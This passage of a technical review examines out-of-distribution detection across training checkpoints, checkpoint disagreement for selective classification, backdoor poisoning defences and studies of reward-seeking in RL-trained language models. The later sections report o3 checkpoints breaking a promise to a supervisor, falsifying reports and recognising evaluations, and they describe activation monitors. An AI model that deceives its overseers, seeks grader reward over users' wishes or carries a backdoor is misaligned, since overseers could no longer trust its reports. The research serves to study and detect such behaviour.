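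The best score is the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, where a low value means OOD. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no test that wrongly flags the same share of ID inputs catches more OOD inputs than a threshold on this ratio. This holds whatever share is wrongly flagged, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

Suppose there are only three kinds of input, A, B and C, with probabilities $P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for ID inputs and $Q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$ for OOD inputs. A detector that uses density under $P$ as its measure of familiarity ranks A highest, then B, then C. An ID input of kind A outranks OOD inputs of kinds B and C, which have a combined probability of 0.4, and ties with OOD inputs of kind A, which have a probability of 0.6. Ties count half, so kind A contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35 to the AUROC. Kinds B and C contribute 0.105 and 0.03, for a total of 0.485, slightly worse than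 chance.

The ratios are 0.83, 3 and 0.67, so ranking by ratio puts B first and reaches 0.615, the highest any detector can achieve on this pair. The table adds two imperfect models, both flatter than $P$, as an underfitted model might be. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood on ID inputs.

| Model | Probabilities of A, B, C | Ranking | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True density $P$ | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | A, B, C | 0.485 | 1.030 |
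| Ratio $P/Q$, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.185, 0.667, 0.148 | B, A, C | 0.615 | 1.347 |
| Imperfect model 1 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | B, A, C | 0.615 | 1.077 |
| Imperfect model 2 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.34 | A, C, B | 0.415 | 1.088 |

The two imperfect models fit the data about equally badly, yet one matches the best possible detector and the other does worse than the true density. The argument therefore proves that an imperfect model can detect anomalies better than the true density, but it gives no reason to expect that a half-trained model's errors will improve detection.

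The scaled ratio has a higher loss than a model that gives all three kinds equal probability, whose loss is 1.099. Training that started from equal probabilities and steadily lowered the loss would therefore never pass through the scaled ratio, though it could pass through other models with the same ranking.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also built an example with images. Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so they used images generated by a fully trained Glow model of CIFAR-10 as ID data, because the model gives their exact density. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of these images for 50 epochs and used CelebA faces as OOD data. The second model fitted the ID images worse than the true density did, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.96. It gave both groups of images lower likelihoods than the true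 density did, and the drop was larger for the faces.

Here a partly trained model outperforms a perfect one, the true density. The comparison covers only one pair of datasets and does not include later checkpoints of the same run, so the second model might have improved further after epoch 50.

### Do the image datasets overlap?

The argument does not apply if the two sources never produce the same input. The true density is then zero for every OOD input and positive for every ID input, so it separates them perfectly.

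Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think the distributions behind different image datasets usually don't overlap. They would not expect to draw an image of a house number from the source of CIFAR-10's photographs, even with unlimited samples, though they admit that nobody can test this. They derived the overlap result as an objection to the typical-set explanation, which has to assume overlap. Montazeran and Köthe therefore explain their results with an argument that assumes overlap, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find implausible for image datasets.

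Overlap is most plausible for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32. Dauncey and colleagues see no meaningful boundary between the two datasets. More training helped the CIFAR-10 Glow model on this pair.

Montazeran and Köthe also write that support overlap increases during training, but they measured the overlap between two histograms of likelihoods. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and training a model does not change the support of the ID or OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against traffic signs, the histogram overlap rose from 0.836 at epoch 50 to 0.864 at the end, while AUROC fell. Greater overlap between histograms usually means a lower AUROC, so the rise is another measure of the decline and does not explain it. The argument also concerns likelihood, whereas most of their results use the gradient-norm score.

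Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failures of likelihood to estimation error. Suppose the ID source produces a million images with equal probability, and the OOD source produces 10,000 other images. If a model shifts 1% of its probability evenly onto the OOD images, each of them gets a probability of 0.000001 and each ID image gets 0.00000099. Every OOD image then has a higher likelihood than every ID image, so the AUROC is 0. But the average loss has risen by only 0.01 nats, or about 0.000005 bits per dimension for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

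The total loss can therefore fall substantially while this small error grows, shrinks or stays the same. Estimation error could explain either a decline or an improvement in detection late in training.

They also prove that no score works against every OOD source, even when it uses the true density. For example, suppose the ID data are points from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. Moving each point onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, produces OOD data that look completely different. Each point still has the same density under the Gaussian, so likelihood separates the two sets no better than chance. Any explanation of why early checkpoints do better must therefore specify the OOD inputs it applies to.

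### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Zhu and colleagues offer their theorem in support of the atypical-example explanation. It replaces the image classifier with the much simpler problem of separating ID inputs from outliers with a flat boundary. The features of ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and those of outliers follow a Gaussian with mean $-\mu$, both with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The detector accepts an input $x$ if $\theta^\top x$ is positive, where $\theta$ is the sum of the ID examples minus the sum of the outliers, divided by the total number of examples.

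An ordinary classifier never trains on outliers, so Zhu and colleagues assume "virtual" ones. They suppose that whatever detection ability the network has could have come from training on some set of auxiliary outliers. They also assume that these lie near the boundary, so that the average of $|2x^\top\mu|$ over them is at most $\sigma^2 k$. In the paper, $k$ is written $|\alpha-\delta^*|+\epsilon$ and represents the mismatch between virtual and real outliers. With $n$ examples and $d$ features, the theorem states that, with high probability,

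$$\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert} \ge \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 k}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

The left side measures how well the detector separates the two Gaussians. As it increases, the detector accepts a smaller share of outliers, so its false-positive rate falls. A smaller $k$ raises the lower bound on the left side and so lowers the upper bound on the false-positive rate.

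For example, let $\sigma = 1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert = 4$, with a very large number of examples. The right side becomes $1 - k/16$. Reducing $k$ from 8 to 2 raises it from 0.5 to 0.875, which lowers the ceiling on the false-positive rate from 31% to 19%. A detector that pointed exactly along $\mu$ would accept only 0.003% of outliers. The ceiling is so loose that it could fall while the actual rate rose.

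The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about the virtual outliers. If they were random draws from their assumed Gaussian, the average of $|2x^\top\mu|$ would be about 32. The right side would then be about −1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful. The theorem is useful only if the virtual outliers lie much closer to the boundary than typical draws.

The theorem contains no epoch, learning rate or number of updates. The symbol $n$ counts examples, and a formula gives $\theta$ directly, without gradient descent. A diagram in the paper shows a network passing from too little learning through a near-optimal stage to too much, but these stages are not derived from the theorem. Zhu and colleagues assume that their method reduces $k$ by making the network forget atypical examples, so the theorem is not evidence that forgetting helps, and support for the atypical-example explanation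 has to come from the experiments.

### Simple features first

Montazeran and Köthe also suggest that detection relies mainly on low-level features, such as dominant colours and textures, which are more prominent early in training. If these features are enough to recognise far OOD inputs, later learning may not improve detection and may even make it worse. They do not test this experimentally, but there is good evidence that networks learn simple patterns first.

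Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the crudest, they drew each class from a Gaussian with that class's mean and covariance, which discards all other information about the images. They made the second with generative adversarial networks, one per class, and the third and most realistic with a large diffusion model. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation, from the same starting parameters, and tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

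The network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as one trained on real images for about the first 50 updates. The match lasted about 1,000 updates for the network trained on adversarial images and about 2,000 for the one trained on diffusion images. Means and covariances therefore accounted for everything useful that the network learned in about the first 50 updates.

Refinetti and colleagues also derived the sequence for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first point along $m$, the difference between the class means. They then turn towards $\Sigma_W^{-1} m$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. This turn gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. After that, the weights respond to fourth-order statistics, which a Gaussian imitation cannot reproduce.

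Other work describes the order in terms of functions. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that networks begin by learning what is essentially a linear classifier. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises a 2019 finding by Rahaman and colleagues that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. If the target is a slow wave plus a fast one, the network fits the slow wave first. Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not the fineness of detail in an image, so this result does not imply that networks learn blurred outlines before textures.

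*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first. Simple patterns may happen to be the frequent ones in natural data. The order of learning would then be closely related to inlier priority.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Zhu and colleagues' classifier detected anomalies best after about 11,800 updates. In the ResNet-18 experiment, even the diffusion images kept pace for only a little over a sixth as long. The two setups differ, but after 11,800 updates the classifier had probably learned much more than simple image statistics.

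### Texture and shape during training

A slower shift from relying on texture to relying on shape might fit the timing better. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, from random initialization to epoch 65. The researchers showed it images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another and checked which class it chose. Texture bias was strong early in training and then declined. Agreement with human ratings of image quality also peaked early, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept rising. The study did not test OOD detection.

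The change can reverse during training. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. They estimated how many neurons in its last convolutional layer encoded shape and how many texture. Shape bias fell until about epoch 12, rose until about epoch 41 and then fell again, while texture bias did the opposite. The pattern also appeared without wrong labels, but it was clear only in the last convolutional layer. The filters in the first layer hardly changed after epoch 13.

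Measurements of shape bias are also hard to interpret. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture did. A network can therefore score higher on shape because it uses texture less, without learning more about shape.

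### Near and far OOD inputs

If a network learns simple features early in training and detailed ones later, far OOD detection should peak early and near OOD detection should keep improving. Near OOD inputs share most of the simple statistics of the training data, so the network needs finer features to detect them.

A result from Belrose and colleagues (2024), which *Position* describes, supports part of this prediction. They tested networks on artificial data that matched real data only in its low-order statistics. The networks' loss on this data first fell and then rose, which means they handled it much like real data early in training but not later.

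The table compares the prediction with AUROC values from the checkpoint experiments. The RoBERTa rows use the Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning and after ten epochs. The Glow rows use the gradient-norm score on single images, at the selected early epoch and at the end of training.

| Model and training data | OOD data | Type | Early | Late | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
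| RoBERTa, 20 Newsgroups | RTE | Far | 1.000 | 0.945 | Yes |
| RoBERTa, news headlines | New topics | Near | 0.550 | 0.887 | Yes |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet32 | Far | 0.983 | 0.909 | Yes |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | Near | 0.589 | 0.700 | Yes |
| Glow, ImageNet32 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | No |
| Glow, ImageNet32 | SVHN | Far | 0.895 | 0.999 | No |
| Glow, GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.908 | 0.922 | No |

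The text results fit well, but the Glow results are split. The ImageNet32 model is the clearest exception. By epoch 40 it could separate its training data from CIFAR-10's very similar photographs, but it still failed to separate some of that data from house numbers, which look nothing like it. Whether OOD data is near or far therefore cannot by itself predict which checkpoint will be better.

Results from fully trained classifiers are mixed too. Unleashing Mask, which partly reverses late training, helped mostly with far OOD images, as the prediction implies. But Cheng and colleagues improved detection of both near and far OOD images by averaging and pruning.

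Simple features may also make the score unreliable. A Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10's pixels contains exactly the statistics that networks learn first, yet its likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.02 when used to detect SVHN images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that flows learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images. Such correlations can give an unfamiliar image a high likelihood.

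### Lost information, or information the score does not use

Reversing the score that produced the AUROC of 0.02 would give 0.98. Nobody would know to reverse it without seeing the OOD images, but the score does contain the information needed to separate the two datasets. Similarly, when detection declines late in training, the final model may still have the features that separated the two groups but the score may no longer use them, or the model may have lost those features.

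Glow is invertible, so its features keep all the information about an image at every checkpoint. The SVHN model must therefore have got worse at detection because its parameters and score began responding differently to the images.

Classifiers can discard information that would help detect anomalies, but Zhu and colleagues' fully trained networks kept at least some of it. On texture images, switching from the energy score to the Mahalanobis distance cut the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 20.0% without changing its parameters, a larger gain than Unleashing Mask's. On other OOD datasets, Mahalanobis was much worse than energy. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images, for example, was 81.6%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to texture features.

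The pruning variant of Unleashing Mask improved far OOD detection without changing any weights, but this does not prove that the finished network had kept what it had learned by an earlier checkpoint. Learning which weights to switch off is itself a form of training. The technique comes from Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who used it to find accurate classifiers inside networks with random weights.

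### Intermediate layers of a finished model

Another way to recover unused information is to use a network's intermediate layers as well as its final one. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this on fully trained vision models, including CLIP, the self-supervised model DINOv2 and supervised vision transformers. With CLIP, they passed each layer's features through the model's final projection and compared the result with text descriptions of the known classes. The confidence of the best match was that layer's score.

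A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the last, worked better for some models. To choose the layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues took a set of unlabelled ID images and made a histogram of the images' average scores for each combination of layers. They chose the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy, meaning that its scores were the most concentrated.

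This rule needs no OOD data, but low entropy does not guarantee good detection. For example, a score that gave every image the same value would have zero entropy but detect nothing.

The study reports improvements of up to 10% on far OOD and over 7% on near OOD compared with other methods that need no training. The table compares CLIP's last layer with the selected combination.

| CLIP model and test | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, several layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, several layers |
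|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, four far OOD sets | 45.6% | 29.0% | 0.899 | 0.934 |
| ViT-B/16, four far OOD sets | 42.3% | 30.7% | 0.908 | 0.935 |
| ViT-L/14, four far OOD sets | 37.2% | 37.1% | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Two near OOD sets | 85.1% | 74.8% | 0.681 | 0.757 |

Using only the last layer of a finished model can therefore miss useful information. The near OOD gain is also evidence against the idea that less processed features help only with far OOD inputs. But the largest CLIP model gained almost nothing, and supervised vision transformers changed very little. Most of the checkpoint studies use supervised classifiers, so CLIP's gains may not carry over to them. However, Lee and colleagues did get a large improvement by applying the Mahalanobis distance to the earlier layers of a supervised CIFAR-10 network, so the choice of score probably matters too.

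Combining several layers of a finished model has practical advantages over using an early checkpoint. The finished model provides both the label and the OOD score in a single pass. On ViT-B/16, reading all the layers raised peak memory from 0.57 to 0.63 GB and added about 3% to the time per image. Choosing the combination there took about 50 seconds, but the best combination differed between ID datasets, so each new one needs its own selection.

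An intermediate layer still differs from an early checkpoint because it has been through all of training. If training has changed every layer, using features from more of them may not help. Text encoders provide some evidence of this, since Colombo and colleagues' TRUSTED score got worse as fine-tuning went on even though it averages the features of all layers.

A direct test would be to save the features of every layer at each checkpoint and train a small classifier on them to separate ID inputs from known OOD inputs. If this classifier stayed accurate while the ordinary score became less accurate, the features would still contain the information needed to separate the inputs. If the classifier also became less accurate, training would have removed that information or made it harder to extract.

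The last table lists each explanation's predictions and the evidence that would count against it as the cause of a change in detection. The overlap argument is a theorem, so an experiment can't refute it, but could show that it doesn't explain the change.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Support overlap | Some imperfect model beats the true density, at no particular stage of training | The same early advantage on artificial data where the two sources share no inputs |
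| Estimation error | Small errors in density ruin detection with almost no effect on the loss | The same failure when the score uses the exact density of ID data that share no inputs with the OOD data |
| Atypical examples | Detection holds up if training leaves out the images learned last | An equal decline with and without those images |
| Order of learning | Far OOD detection peaks early while near OOD detection keeps improving | Near OOD detection peaking as early as far OOD detection in the same runs |
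| Information the score does not use | Another score or more layers recover the lost performance from the final model | A classifier trained on the features of all layers declining as well |
| Inlier priority | Anomalies in the training set stand out until the network fits them | The same decline after removing the anomalies |
| Neural collapse | Detection improves as classes tighten, if OOD inputs stay outside the clusters | Tighter classes and well-separated OOD inputs without better detection |
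| Double descent over epochs | Detection recovers if training continues past the dip | A decline that continues long after the network has fitted its training data |

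## Training history as a safety signal

Developers save checkpoints so they can resume interrupted training runs. A finished model therefore often comes with a partial record of its training. There are at least three ways to use that record for safety. Developers can run an early checkpoint alongside the deployed model to flag unfamiliar inputs. They can also score an input by how its predicted label changed from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when the model learned a particular behaviour.

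The detection experiments on Glow, DenseNet-101 and RoBERTa measured how well a single checkpoint's score separates ID from OOD inputs. They are direct evidence only about early checkpoints as input detectors. They did not test whether an unstable label is wrong or whether a model became less honest during training, so those questions need separate evidence.

### Disagreement between checkpoints

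A selective classifier may decline to label an input, for example by passing it to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and its error is the share of those labels that are wrong. Declining more inputs reduces coverage but usually lowers the error. The inputs may all be in-distribution, since the aim is to catch mistakes rather than inputs from unfamiliar sources.

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, built such a classifier from saved checkpoints. The method compares each checkpoint's label for a new input with the final model's label. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, where $t$ is the checkpoint's time as a fraction of the training run.

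On training images, disagreement is common at the start and rare later, so a late disagreement is unusual for an image that resembles them. Rabanser and colleagues guessed that test images that behave like training images are mostly the ones the network labels correctly. In their measurements, disagreement on correctly labelled test images followed nearly the same curve as on training images, while disagreement on misclassified ones continued for much of the run.

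With the sign reversed so that a higher score means a less reliable label, their main score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_t a_t\, t^{k}}{\sum_t a_t}$$

or 0 if no checkpoint disagrees. It is the average of $t^k$ over the checkpoints that disagree, and $k = 0.05$ worked best.

Suppose there are ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and take $k = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple. For image A, the checkpoints at 0.1 and 0.2 disagree with the final label, so the score is 0.15. For image B, those at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 disagree, and the score is 0.40. For image C, only the checkpoint at 0.8 disagrees, and the score is 0.80. With $k = 0.05$, the scores become 0.907, 0.942 and 0.989, and the order of the images does not change.

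The score rates image B as more reliable than image C, even though B has the same late disagreement as C plus three earlier ones, because the formula averages over disagreements instead of adding them up. A simpler version of the score uses only the last disagreement and would tie B with C. It did worse in the experiments, probably because a single late disagreement can happen just because of which batch came last.

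The theory behind the score is loose. Rabanser and colleagues start from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Here it limits how often a training image would show a given level of disagreement. Their lemma presents this as a limit on the probability that the new image belongs to the training set, which is a different quantity. They don't guarantee correctness, so the case for the score depends on its results.

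### Coverage at a fixed error rate

Rabanser and colleagues trained VGG16 networks for 300 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 50 batches, or about 2,350 checkpoints on CIFAR-10. The table gives the coverage each method reached at a fixed error, averaged over five runs. Self-adaptive training, the strongest competitor, feeds intermediate predictions back into the loss. The softmax column uses the final model's top probability.

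| Dataset | Error allowed | Checkpoint disagreement | Self-adaptive training | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 85.8% |
| | 1% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| | 0.5% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| SVHN | 1% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| | 0.5% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 70.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 1% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| | 0.5% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 68.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network mislabels about 607 of the 10,000 test images when it has to label them all. At the 1% setting, the disagreement score accepts 8,640 images, of which about 86 are mislabeled. It rejects the other 1,360, including about 840 that the network labeled correctly. The softmax score would accept only 7,910 images at the same error rate.

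The disagreement score clearly outperforms softmax, but it beats self-adaptive training by less than one point at best and slightly trails it on cats and dogs. Its practical advantage is that it needs no change to the network or the loss, so it works on any model whose developer kept the checkpoints. Using 25 to 50 checkpoints already gave competitive results, and using hundreds helped mainly at very low error rates.

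These tests used images from the same source as the training data, so how well the score detects OOD images is an open question. The predicted label of an OOD image that sits between classes may well change during training, and the score would then flag the image. An OOD image that shares a strong, simple feature with one class, such as a blue background, could keep the same label throughout training, and the score would miss it. PANDA's detector also scores each image at several checkpoints, but it measures distance from a centre instead of comparing labels, so its results do not answer the question.

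*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) restates the method under the name SPTD and illustrates it with a linear classifier trained on artificial data for 1,000 epochs. The disagreement score marked larger regions as unreliable than the softmax score, which was overconfident there. This supports the intuition, though a linear classifier is much simpler than a deployed system.

Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that selective classifiers disproportionately reject inputs from minority groups. Networks tend to learn unusual members of a class late, so a score that penalises late disagreement could have the same effect. The paper does not report rejection rates by group.

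### Poisoned examples that the network fits first

Late learning is an unreliable sign of an anomaly, and poisoned training data can reverse it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network then gives that label to any image with the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

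Yige Li and colleagues reported in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) that networks fit images containing a backdoor trigger much faster than clean ones, and faster still when the attack is stronger. The trigger is a simple feature that predicts the label perfectly, so the network can lower its loss on these images without learning what they depict.

The gradient sums that explain inlier priority also explain the reversal. In the earlier example, the network was slow to fit the 96 outliers because their gradients, each of length 10, mostly cancelled. If a shared trigger makes those gradients point the same way, their sum has length 960, and each outlier's loss falls by about $9{,}600\eta$ per step, almost as fast as the $9{,}904\eta$ for each inlier. Real clean images come from several classes and vary in content, so their gradients partly cancel, and the network can fit the poisoned images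 faster.

Li and colleagues use this early fit to defend against poisoned data. In the first part of training, they reverse the update for any example whose loss drops below a set level, much like flooding applied to each example separately. The losses of clean images then stay near that level, while those of poisoned images still fall below it because the network fits them quickly. The method sets aside roughly the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Later in training, it raises the loss on these examples to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

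The defence flags the examples with the lowest loss, whereas an ordinary outlier detector flags those with the highest. An autoencoder that flags high-loss records could therefore miss a consistent group of poisoned ones, and deleting late-learned examples from a training set could leave them all in place. Early fitting does not prove poisoning, since a very typical photograph of an aeroplane against a plain sky is also easy to fit. If weaker attacks take longer to learn, images poisoned with a trigger that varies from image to image may have losses similar to those of ordinary examples, so the defence could miss them.

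Checkpoint disagreement would probably also miss backdoors. If the network learns the trigger in the first few epochs, the final model and nearly every checkpoint will give a triggered test image the attacker's label. The disagreement score would then be close to its minimum, and the selective classifier would accept the label as one of its most reliable. Rabanser and colleagues did not test poisoned models, so this is a prediction from the formula.

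A checkpoint from before the poisoning would be more useful. If the poisoned data arrived only during fine-tuning, the pre-trained network never learned the trigger, and the triggered image would not look typical of the attacker's target class in its features. Choosing such a checkpoint would require knowing which stage of training to trust.

### Comparing checkpoints to study behaviour

The third use of training history is to test the checkpoints themselves. Most recent work concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what it expects the grader to reward, even when users or developers want something else, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one trying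 to do what users and developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on different sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then face the same task, and any difference in their behavior indicates whose preference the model follows.

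The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test. OpenAI reports in a post on situational awareness that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from one RL run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke it, with about 300 attempts per cell.

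| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. After fine-tuning on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent in general. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, but mostly kept it when they described one that rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

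Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For these they compared log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the documents say that the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when the other authority prefers it. Log-odds keep a change near 0% or 100% from looking too small. Applied to the promises in the table, the formula gives 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

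Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of three other authorities (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) grew during RL. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. This is a good control, because a general increase in sensitivity to the documents would have widened them too. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems and on the promise test, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

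The team first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four evaluations. The user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four, perhaps because the original model already did.

None of this measures how well a model detects unusual inputs. Both copies receive the same task, and no score separates familiar inputs from OOD ones, so there is no AUROC to report. A later checkpoint could be more reward-seeking and still detect anomalies better, or the reverse. The procedure also requires too much fine-tuning for routine monitoring. The style tests alone needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total.

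The trend may not hold for other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically verified rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides the length of their RL training, so the failed replication limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not show that it was wrong.

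Researchers are developing theory to explain when such behaviours spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. It is meant to identify the cause of a misaligned trait early enough to remove that cause. This framework also concerns model behaviour rather than the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

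*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation shows why that could happen. Suppose that each update in an environment where a habit is rewarded multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.1. A habit that starts at 5% and is rewarded in every environment reaches 50% after about 31 updates. A trick that starts at 5% but is rewarded in only one of 20 equally common environments needs about 620. Thinking about the grader is useful in nearly every environment, so diverse training favours it over narrow tricks. This calculation greatly simplifies real training and ignores competition between the two behaviours.

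### Signals inside the checkpoints

Behavioural tests find only what someone thought to test for, so several groups have looked for changes inside the network. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's features through RL with a fixed sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. The changes were small and gradual, and most affected formatting features in the late layers. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from RL.

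A monitor that raised an alarm when the features moved a long way might therefore have raised none, even if behaviour had changed in an important way. More targeted measurements could do better. Højmark and colleagues describe a report by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 in which simple classifiers, trained on the model's activations, distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not. This distinction and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders both grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, behaviour changed and training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation affected what the model did.

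Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, studied how parameters change during training. One of their measures is the share of parameters that move in the same direction as in the previous update, which would be 0.5 by chance. They computed it for 30 combinations of network and optimizer on CIFAR-10, and for public checkpoints of three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Small auxiliary parameters, such as biases, moved more predictably than the large weight matrices. In the Pythia models, different parts changed at different times, and no single event in the loss curve accounted for all the changes. The loss is therefore an incomplete record of a run, but the study does not link any of these changes to safety or OOD detection.

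Other signals are meant for choosing a checkpoint. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose keeping the one with the smallest gradient in its output layer. For a batch of $B$ labelled examples the quantity is

$$\lVert g \rVert = \left\lVert \tfrac{1}{B}(P - Y)Z^{\top} \right\rVert$$

where $P$ holds the predicted probabilities, $Y$ the correct labels and $Z$ the features. It needs no separate validation set and costs very little, since the gradient does not pass through the rest of the network. Over 25 ImageNet classifiers, it had a correlation of −0.845 with accuracy, and the checkpoint it picked was usually within 0.03 of the best accuracy in the run. Wu and Summa call these results illustrative and leave rigorous tests to a later paper.

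The rule could be a poor way to choose a checkpoint for OOD detection. The gradient approaches zero as $P$ approaches $Y$, so on training data the rule favours the checkpoint that fits the examples most closely. Zhu and colleagues' classifiers had become worse at detection in a similar state, when their training loss was near zero. If detection peaked at epoch 60 and accuracy at epoch 100, a rule that predicted accuracy well would choose epoch 100.

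Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, come closer to the problem by choosing a checkpoint for unseen inputs using only labelled data from the original source. Within each class, their method links images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in feature space, then measures how complex the network of links is, how regular it is locally, and whether it has gaps or loops. A weighted sum of these measurements ranks the checkpoints. The method learns the weights by requiring that the score stay the same when the features are rotated or a little noise is added to them, and get worse when the labels are shuffled.

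The score tracked performance on corrupted images and several other shifts, and in the main tests it picked checkpoints almost as good as the best available. But "OOD" in this work refers to accuracy on shifted inputs, such as labeling a blurred cat as a cat. An anomaly detector has to flag new classes, such as a new kind of animal, and a network that tolerates unfamiliar appearances could be worse at that. Anyone who wanted to use the method for detection would first have to compare its ranking of checkpoints with their AUROC on new classes.

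### Running an early checkpoint beside the deployed model

Choosing the checkpoint is the hardest practical problem, because developers have to do it before they see the anomalies. The signals above are designed for accuracy, label-free stopping rules were designed for contaminated training sets, and the oracle checkpoint is by definition unavailable. Developers can instead use a stand-in set of OOD inputs, as Zhu and colleagues did to tune Unleashing Mask, or fix an epoch in advance. A stand-in set is useful only to the extent that it resembles the anomalies that arrive later. A fixed epoch is specific to one training schedule, so a developer who changes the learning rate, the batch size or the data would have to choose again.

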